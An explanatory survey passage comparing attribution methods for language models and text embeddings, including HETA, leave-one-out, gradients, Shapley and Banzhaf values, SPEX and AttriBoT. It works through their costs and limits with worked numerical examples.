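If gradients miss effects because the output curves, measuring the curvature should help. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) do this for language models in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, using the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that show how fast each slope changes. Computing the whole table would take too long, so they estimate each token's part by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors.

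A token's score in HETA is

M × (0.5 × S + 0.5 × I)

M is the token's share of the information that flows through the attention layers to the predicted word. S is the token's sensitivity according to the Hessian. I is the change in the predicted probabilities when the token is masked. The last part is a form of leave-one-out, so HETA combines derivatives with deletion. Pramanik and colleagues report that removing any of the parts lowered the scores.

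They use the function log(1 + eᶻ), which is almost flat when z is well below zero, to show why slopes aren't enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a word such as "not" keeps z at −6 and that removing it would raise z to 2. The output would rise by 2.12, but the slope at −6 gives an estimate of only 0.02. Adding the curvature at −6 raises the estimate to about 0.10, still far too low, because the function is nearly flat there and its curvature is tiny too. The relevant bend is somewhere between the full text and the edited text, and derivatives at the full text can't locate it. Masking the word would show the effect directly.

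On one collection with the model GPT-J, HETA scored 10.3 for comprehensiveness, against 2.05 for the next best method and 1.87 for integrated gradients. The size of this lead is hard to interpret because the test Pramanik and colleagues used lets methods remove different numbers of words. Huang and Chan had criticised this kind of test three months earlier.

They also built 2,000 paragraphs by joining part of a story to a passage that answers a science question. A good method should give high scores to words in the science passage and low scores to words in the story. The measure, as described, scales the scores in each paragraph to add up to 1, then subtracts the story's total from the science passage's total. With GPT-J, HETA got 4.80 and integrated gradients got −0.34. HETA's scores are never negative, so its result couldn't exceed 1 on the scale described, and the published numbers must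 use a different scale.

### A limit on methods whose scores add up

Some disagreement is unavoidable because no single score can describe everything about a model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves this for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a reference. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sums of its scores for each model. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. For sufficiently flexible classes of models, including neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves near an input.

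Suppose a model's only input is a word, and its output is 0 when the word is absent and 1 when it is fully present. The output might rise steadily from 0 to 1, or it might rise to 2 when the word is half present and then fall back to 1. Completeness requires the word's score to be 1 in both cases, so nobody can tell from the score whether strengthening the word slightly would raise the output, as in the first case, or lower it, as in the second.

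Leave-one-out also gives 1 in both cases, which is the correct effect of removing the word. The plain gradient is 1 in the first model and −2 in the second, which correctly describes the effect of a small change. Neither method is complete in general, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what question to ask, then running the model repeatedly to answer it. If the question is what a text's embedding would be without a word, that means deleting the word.

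### Disagreement that comes from the map

Even if deletion and gradients identified the same words for an embedding, they could identify different words for a document map. MDS fits all the distances between texts at once, so an edited text's position depends on which other texts are included.

Suppose the embedding of document X is 3 units from that of document A. Deleting a word from X produces the text X′, whose embedding is 4 units from X's and 5 units from A's. The three embeddings form a right-angled triangle, so they can't be placed on a line without distorting the distances between them. The table shows where MDS places the points on a one-dimensional map if it keeps A at 0 and minimises the squared errors in the distances.

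| Way of placing the edited text | Position of X | Position of X′ |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the map, then add X′ | 3 | 6 |
| Fit A, X and X′ together | 2.33 | 5.67 |
| Replace X with X′ and fit again | (not on the map) | 5 |
| Estimate from the gradient | 3 | 3 |

On the frozen map, X′ would have to be at 5 to be the right distance from A and at 7 to be the right distance from X, so the best compromise is 6. Fitting all three points together spreads the error over all the distances, so X moves as well. Replacing X with X′ leaves only one distance to match, and the fit is perfect. Of the three methods, replacement also comes closest to the map we would have if the author had never written the word.

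The gradient gives no movement because the deletion shifts the embedding at right angles to the line between A and X, and a very small step in that direction doesn't change the distance from A. The full step increases that distance from 3 to 5. The curvature here comes entirely from the way the map uses distances, not from the encoder.

One extra text would have much less influence on a map of thousands of documents than in this example. But DeepSE creates many edited texts. If it tried ten words in each of the 61 articles in its first case study, it would create 610 edited texts, which could determine most of the layout if they were all fitted together with the articles.

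It is unclear whether DeepSE adds the edited texts out-of-sample, to a map already fitted to the original texts, or fits all the texts together. The objection from Liu, North and Faust assumes out-of-sample placement, but Bian and colleagues, who built DeepSE, list this only as a possible future improvement. Chris North co-wrote both papers. Bian and colleagues' account suggests a joint fit. If so, the objection should be that the edited texts disturb the map, not that DeepSE adds them too late.

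The gradient method estimates what would happen if the edited text replaced the original. To check this directly, one could replace the document and fit the map again. The new map might be rotated or mirrored, since neither changes the distances, so one would have to align the two maps before measuring any movement. On a t-SNE map, a gradient describes only the slope on one side of a break between clusters, so a word could have a tiny gradient even though deleting it would move the document to another cluster.

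## What it costs to delete words one by one and in combination

DeepSE deletes one word at a time. For N documents with M distinct words each, this takes N × M re-embeddings, as Bian and colleagues themselves point out, so a document with twice as many distinct words takes twice as many. The number grows combinatorially only when someone deletes words in combination. Liu, North and Faust confuse the two when they blame "combinatorial runs" for the amount of computation DeepSE needs.

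| Words deleted together, from a document with 200 distinct words | Edited texts to embed |
|---|---|
| One | 200 |
| Two | 19,900 |
| Three | 1,313,400 |
| Any number | about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |

A computer that embedded a billion texts per second would need about 5 × 10⁴³ years for the last row.

*PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) similarly claims that the computation LIME and SHAP need grows exponentially with sentence length. The number of possible edited texts does grow that fast, but both methods test only a sample of them, and the user chooses its size. In the comparison in *PLEX*, the samples ranged from 256 to 8,192 texts.

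Re-embedding a single document 200 times is rarely a problem. At a hypothetical price of 2 cents per million tokens, explaining a 500-token document would cost a fifth of a cent. Explaining a whole collection in advance takes about 200 times as much computation as embedding it did, but analysts can often avoid this by explaining only the documents they select.

Deleting words in combination is still useful because texts can repeat information and words often work as phrases. In the earlier example of a text that mentions a river twice, deleting either mention lowered the output by 0.16, while deleting both lowered it by 0.96. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a phrase, "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately label "never" and "fails" as positive, even though only their combination is positive.

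### Forward passes and backward passes

DeepSE tries only the words that receive the most attention inside BERT, and Bian and colleagues report that it explained 61 articles in 0.83 seconds. The gradient method needs two backward passes per document. Liu, North and Faust found that each pass took about a second and that their software couldn't run them in parallel, so 61 articles would take about two minutes. Recording the operations for the backward passes also made the embedding and mapping about 12% slower.

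These timings don't show that deletion is faster in general. The two systems used different pipelines, and neither group timed the other's method on its own hardware. The backward passes also had to go through every step of the map calculation, which may account for much of the time. DeepSE would have taken longer without its attention filter. If the filter kept ten words per article and the time grew in proportion, trying all 200 words would take about 17 seconds.

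Two backward passes are enough only for the two coordinates of a map, so the comparison changes for other outputs.

| Output to explain, for a document with 200 distinct words | Leave-one-out | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| All 768 entries of an embedding | 200 forward passes | 768 backward passes |
| Position on a map | 200 forward passes, plus placing the edited texts | 2 backward passes |
| Similarity to one other text | 200 forward passes | 1 backward pass |

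A backward pass also typically takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. For the embedding as a whole, leave-one-out therefore takes much less computation than gradients in this example, and the difference is larger for encoders whose embeddings have 4,096 entries. The two methods take similar amounts of computation only if a document has far more distinct words.

Tracing a similarity back to pairs of words can also use a lot of memory. Opitz and colleagues note that it takes 2 × D backward passes for embeddings with D entries, and that the tables of derivatives can require large GPUs. For a text of 500 tokens, with 768 entries in the embedding and in each token's vector, one table holds 295 million numbers, or about 1.2 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

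For one search result, gradients take less computation than leave-one-out, because a single backward pass scores every word in the document. But the 200 edited embeddings from leave-one-out can be stored and reused. They take up about 0.6 megabytes, and explaining the document's match with a new query then takes only 200 dot products, whereas gradients need another backward pass. After about a hundred queries for the same document, leave-one-out has used less computation in total.

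### Pairs of words from two texts

Explaining a similarity with pairs of words, one from each text, seems to require deleting words in combination, but embeddings allow a large saving.

Let A and B be the embeddings of two texts, with their dot product as the similarity. Deleting word i from the first text gives the embedding Aᵢ, and deleting word j from the second gives Bⱼ. The joint effect of the two words is the part of the change in similarity that the separate deletions don't account for:

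joint effect = A · B − Aᵢ · B − A · Bⱼ + Aᵢ · Bⱼ

This factorises into

joint effect = (A − Aᵢ) · (B − Bⱼ)

The joint effect is therefore the dot product of the two embedding shifts, so if the texts have M₁ and M₂ distinct words, M₁ + M₂ re-embeddings are enough to compute the joint effects of all M₁ × M₂ pairs. For texts with 200 and 150 distinct words, 350 re-embeddings cover 30,000 pairs.

In the invented example from the beginning, "The river bank flooded" has the embedding (0.80, 0.60) and "A walk by the river" has the embedding (1, 0), so their similarity is 0.80. Deleting "river" from the first text changes its embedding to (0.60, 0.80) and lowers the similarity to 0.60. Suppose that deleting "river" from only the second text changes its embedding to (0, 1), which also lowers the similarity to 0.60. If the two effects were independent, deleting both words would lower the similarity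 to 0.40. Instead it would be 0.80 again, because neither text would mention a river. The joint effect is the difference, 0.40. It also equals the dot product of the two shifts, (0.20, −0.20) and (1, −1), where each shift is the original embedding minus the new one.

The formula is also exact for cosine similarity if every embedding, including those of the edited texts, has length 1. It works with online services because it only needs embeddings. It doesn't work for two words in the same text, because the encoder then has to process a version with both words missing. The joint effects also don't add up to the similarity, unlike the scores from integrated Jacobians.

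*Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) uses the same separation for encoders that compare images with texts. The method hides random parts of the image and random words of the caption, encodes the two sides separately and compares every edited image with every edited caption. A thousand of each would give a million similarities from 2,000 encoder runs. In the paper's tests, this made running the model over 20 times faster, but the whole method only about 5 times faster, because fitting the scores also takes time.

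### Making leave-one-out cheaper

DeepSE's attention filter reduces the number of re-embeddings from N × M to N × m, where m is a small fixed number. However, the filter can skip a word that gets little attention even if deleting it would move the text a long way. Jain and Wallace's results suggest that this could happen often, since attention in their classifiers agreed only weakly with leave-one-out. Attention also doesn't take the map into account. Analysts can check the filter on a small sample of documents by deleting each distinct word in turn and counting how many of the five most influential words the filter missed. For 20 documents with 200 distinct words each, this takes 4,000 re-embeddings.

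Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, tested other shortcuts for finding which sentences or paragraphs in a source led a language model to give a particular answer. If the output is the probability of the answer, leave-one-out on a source with 100 passages takes 101 forward passes. Their target models had 70 and 72 billion parameters, so each forward pass took a lot of compute.

Their first shortcut is to save the model's intermediate results. In a model with causal attention, removing a passage changes nothing before it, so the saved results for the earlier text can be reused. This avoids about half of the computation in theory, and made the method about 1.6 times faster in practice, with almost no change in the scores. It would also work for encoders with causal attention, such as Qwen3 Embedding, but not for BERT-style encoders, where every token's representation depends on the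 whole text.

Another shortcut is to remove each paragraph in turn, then remove sentences one at a time from only the highest-scoring paragraphs. This assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores, and the correlation between the two was 0.97. For embeddings, the same approach could start with sentences and move on to words. In a document with 20 sentences of 25 words, testing every sentence and then every word in the four highest-scoring sentences takes 120 re-embeddings instead of 500. But this could discard a sentence because two of its words move the embedding in opposite directions. The shortcut also works better for single occurrences of a word than for words that appear throughout a document.

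The third shortcut uses a smaller model from the same family. Scores from a model with 8 billion parameters correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion model, and scores from a model with 1 billion parameters correlated at 0.88. The small model can also shortlist passages for the large one. The 8-billion model's top ten passages included 85% of the passages with unusually high scores in the large model.

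*AttriBoT* combined its shortcuts to make leave-one-out more than 300 times faster. The results were still closer to the large model's exact scores than those of earlier methods, including gradients and attention. That comparison favours *AttriBoT*, because its shortcuts also work by removing text and the exact scores come from leave-one-out. The experiments removed whole passages and measured the probability of an answer. For single words, a small encoder's scores might match a large one's less closely, especially if the two were trained on different data.

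### Shapley values

Leave-one-out always starts from the full text, which is why repeated words score low. Shapley values avoid this by averaging a word's effect over all the orders in which the words of a text could be added. In the river example, the first mention added raises the output from 0 to 0.80, and the second raises it from 0.80 to 0.96. Each mention comes first in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is

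(0.80 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.48

The two values add up to 0.96, the full effect, whereas the two leave-one-out scores add up to only 0.32.

Computing exact Shapley values requires embedding every possible selection of words, which is about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ texts for 200 words, so in practice people estimate them. One way is to shuffle the words, add them one at a time and embed the text after each addition. One shuffled order takes 200 re-embeddings and gives one measurement for each word. A hundred orders take 20,000 re-embeddings, a hundred times as many as leave-one-out. The random error falls with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders.

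The 20,000 re-embeddings are also enough for every later query. After each addition, one can record the change in the whole embedding instead of measuring a similarity. Averaging these changes for each word gives a vector Φ, and the word's Shapley value for the similarity to any query with embedding q is Φ · q.

KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, estimates Shapley values by fitting the same kind of formula as LIME to a sample of texts with missing words. The texts don't count equally. The total weight of all texts that keep s of the M words is proportional to

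1 / (s × (M − s))

For a 200-word text, the versions that keep 199 words and the versions that keep only one each have about 50 times the total weight of the versions that keep 100. The estimate therefore depends heavily on texts that are almost complete or almost empty, and the almost empty ones are very unlike anything in an encoder's training data.

Replacing the model with a simpler one can make exact Shapley values quick to compute. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this to find which tokens in a source led a language model to write a particular token. The simpler model finds places in the source where the preceding text resembles what the language model had written so far, then predicts the next token by a vote among the tokens that follow those places. The number of steps needed to compute exact Shapley values for this kind of vote grows only with the square of the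 number of tokens. On two collections, the method was 11 to 23% more accurate than earlier ones at finding the right source tokens. But the values are exact only for the vote, and the language model may have produced the token for other reasons.

### Keeping most of the text

Baniecki and colleagues use weighted Banzhaf values partly to avoid texts that are almost empty. These values keep each word with a fixed probability p, independently of the others, and average the effect of adding the word in question. In the river example, the value for each mention is

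p × 0.16 + (1 − p) × 0.80

If p is 0.5, this gives 0.48, the same as the Shapley value. If p is 0.9, it gives 0.22. If p is 1, the other mention is always present, and the result is the leave-one-out score of 0.16. Lowering p therefore reveals repetition better but makes the edited texts less natural.

Independence also lets the researchers choose the hidden parts of the image separately from those of the caption, which the saving described earlier requires. Nobody knows whether Shapley values can be divided this way.

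Baniecki and colleagues calculated scores for single tokens and for pairs, and tested values of p from 0.3 to 0.7. Scores calculated with p at 0.7 better predicted the effect of removing up to half of the input, while those calculated with p at 0.3 better predicted the effect of larger removals.

Another test shows what single scores miss. The researchers joined four pictures into one image and wrote a caption naming one to four of the objects shown. They then checked whether each word's scores pointed to the right picture. A perfect result would be 1.

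| Scores for the encoder CLIP | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Single tokens, Shapley | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Single tokens, Banzhaf | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Pairs, Shapley | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Pairs, Banzhaf with p = 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Scores for single tokens can show that a word and part of an image both matter, but not that they belong together. The same limit should apply when comparing two texts that share several topics. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies the framework to an encoder for medical images and text.

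The number of pairs grows quickly here too. An image with 196 patches and a caption with 30 tokens have 25,425 pairs, counting those within the image and within the caption. Baniecki and colleagues first score each patch and token separately and then, by default, examine only pairs among the top 72, which leaves 2,556. This would miss a pair whose members both look unimportant alone.

### Finding larger groups of words

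Methods that score every possible group of words become impractical beyond about 20 words. SPEX, a method by Kang and colleagues, extends the limit to about 1,000 by assuming that only a few groups have a large effect. It describes the model's output as a sum of contributions from groups of words, and chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, the kind that lets a receiver repair a garbled message. Each important group then leaves a recognisable pattern in the outputs, so SPEX can identify it without testing every possible group.

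SPEX needs about 20,000 forward passes for a text of 100 words. That number grows only with the logarithm of the number of words, so a text of 1,000 words needs about 30,000. SPEX predicted the outputs for randomly masked texts up to 20% better than methods that score words separately.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of passes about tenfold. It builds on the observation that when a group of words has a large effect, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. For the most important groups, more than 80% of the subgroups with one word left out also had large effects. Decision trees learn such patterns well because they add one condition at a time. ProxySPEX therefore trains small decision trees to predict the model's output from the list of masked words, then identifies the important groups from the trees. About 200 groups were enough to describe the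 output well.

ProxySPEX reduced running time by less than it reduced passes, because training the trees also takes time. It was about 3 times faster than SPEX on a small sentiment classifier and about 5 times faster on CLIP. For a text of 200 words, the settings that Butler and colleagues tested require about 3,000 to 12,000 passes, which is 15 to 60 times as many as leave-one-out. That many passes may be reasonable for one puzzling document, but they are hardly practical for a whole collection.

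The CLIP result is the most relevant to embeddings, but it comes from images with short captions, so the important groups in a long document could be larger or more numerous.

### Searching with a limited budget

Sometimes the goal is to find the best set of words to delete, such as the ten whose removal moves an embedding the farthest, rather than to score words. Hase and colleagues compared methods for finding the words whose removal most lowered a BERT classifier's confidence. Each method could use at most 1,000 forward and backward passes per text for each set size.

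LIME used nearly all of its passes on edited texts, while integrated gradients used 498 forward and 498 backward passes. Both then chose the words with the highest scores. Random search tried random sets and kept the best. Parallel local search, which Hase and colleagues introduced, started from ten random sets. It repeatedly swapped words in each set for words outside it, keeping a swap if the classifier's confidence fell further.

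The table shows the fall in confidence in percentage points (higher is better), averaged over removing 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens.

| Collection | Average length | Integrated gradients | LIME | Random search | Parallel local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 24 | 34.0 | 82.2 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| BoolQ | 120 | 16.8 | 52.0 | 55.8 | 72.8 |
| FEVER | 279 | 17.8 | 33.9 | 32.5 | 37.7 |
| MultiRC | 315 | 15.5 | 39.8 | 35.3 | 40.0 |
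| Evidence Inference | 482 | 26.5 | 47.6 | 42.8 | 56.3 |

Random search beat LIME on the two collections with the shortest texts and lost on the others, probably because longer texts have far more possible sets of words to delete. On film reviews short enough for every set to be tried, parallel local search scored 56.28, compared with 56.29 for the best possible result and 52.42 for LIME.

The advantage of local search depends on how many passes it gets. With 250 passes for each set size, it scored 25.8 on FEVER, below random search at 29.1 and well below LIME, which still had its full 1,000 passes. LIME can also reuse the same scores for sets of any size, while a search has to start again for each size.

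The comparison favours both kinds of search because they directly optimise the number that the test measures. This helps if someone wants that particular set of words, but it doesn't make the set a better explanation in other respects. The same search would work for an encoder, without any classes, if it used the length of the embedding shift instead of the classifier's confidence.

Counting passes also hides large differences in speed. On the longest texts, 500 explanations took 2.5 hours with LIME, 5 hours with parallel local search and 11 hours with integrated gradients. Plain gradients, which use one forward and one backward pass per text, took 2.5 minutes but were much worse at finding the right words. Hase and colleagues point out that a GPU runs many forward passes much faster when it processes them together. Leave-one-out benefits because it can test each edited text without waiting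 for the result of another.

### Training a model to predict the scores

Rahulamathavan and colleagues avoid repeated passes by training a small network to imitate LIME or SHAP. They first run LIME or SHAP on about 400 sentences per class. The small network then learns to predict each word's score from two vectors the classifier already produces, one for the word and one that summarises the text. Scoring the words in a new text then takes one run of the classifier and one of the small network.

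This took 0.52 seconds for short sentences, compared with 5.67 seconds for LIME or SHAP with 256 edited texts. With the largest classifier, long sentences and 4,096 edited texts, it cut the number of arithmetic operations by a factor of about 3,600. But each classifier needs its own network, and preparation took about an hour with LIME or three with SHAP, before about six hours of training. Saving about 5 seconds per short sentence makes up for the seven hours needed with LIME after roughly 5,000 sentences.

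*PLEX* reports over 92% agreement with LIME and SHAP in its abstract, but agreement on the most important words was lower. In the emotion classification task, the network and LIME ranked the same word first nearly 80% of the time, but their top three words overlapped by only about 50%. Removing the network's top words lowered the classifiers' accuracy by about as much as removing LIME's or SHAP's, so some of the disagreements may be between words of similar importance.

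A similar network could learn to predict the embedding shifts that leave-one-out measures. It would suit a company that needs to explain one encoder's embeddings of millions of documents. It would be less suitable for finding an encoder's unexpected faults, because a network trained on ordinary texts may give an unusual word, such as a sticky token, an ordinary score.
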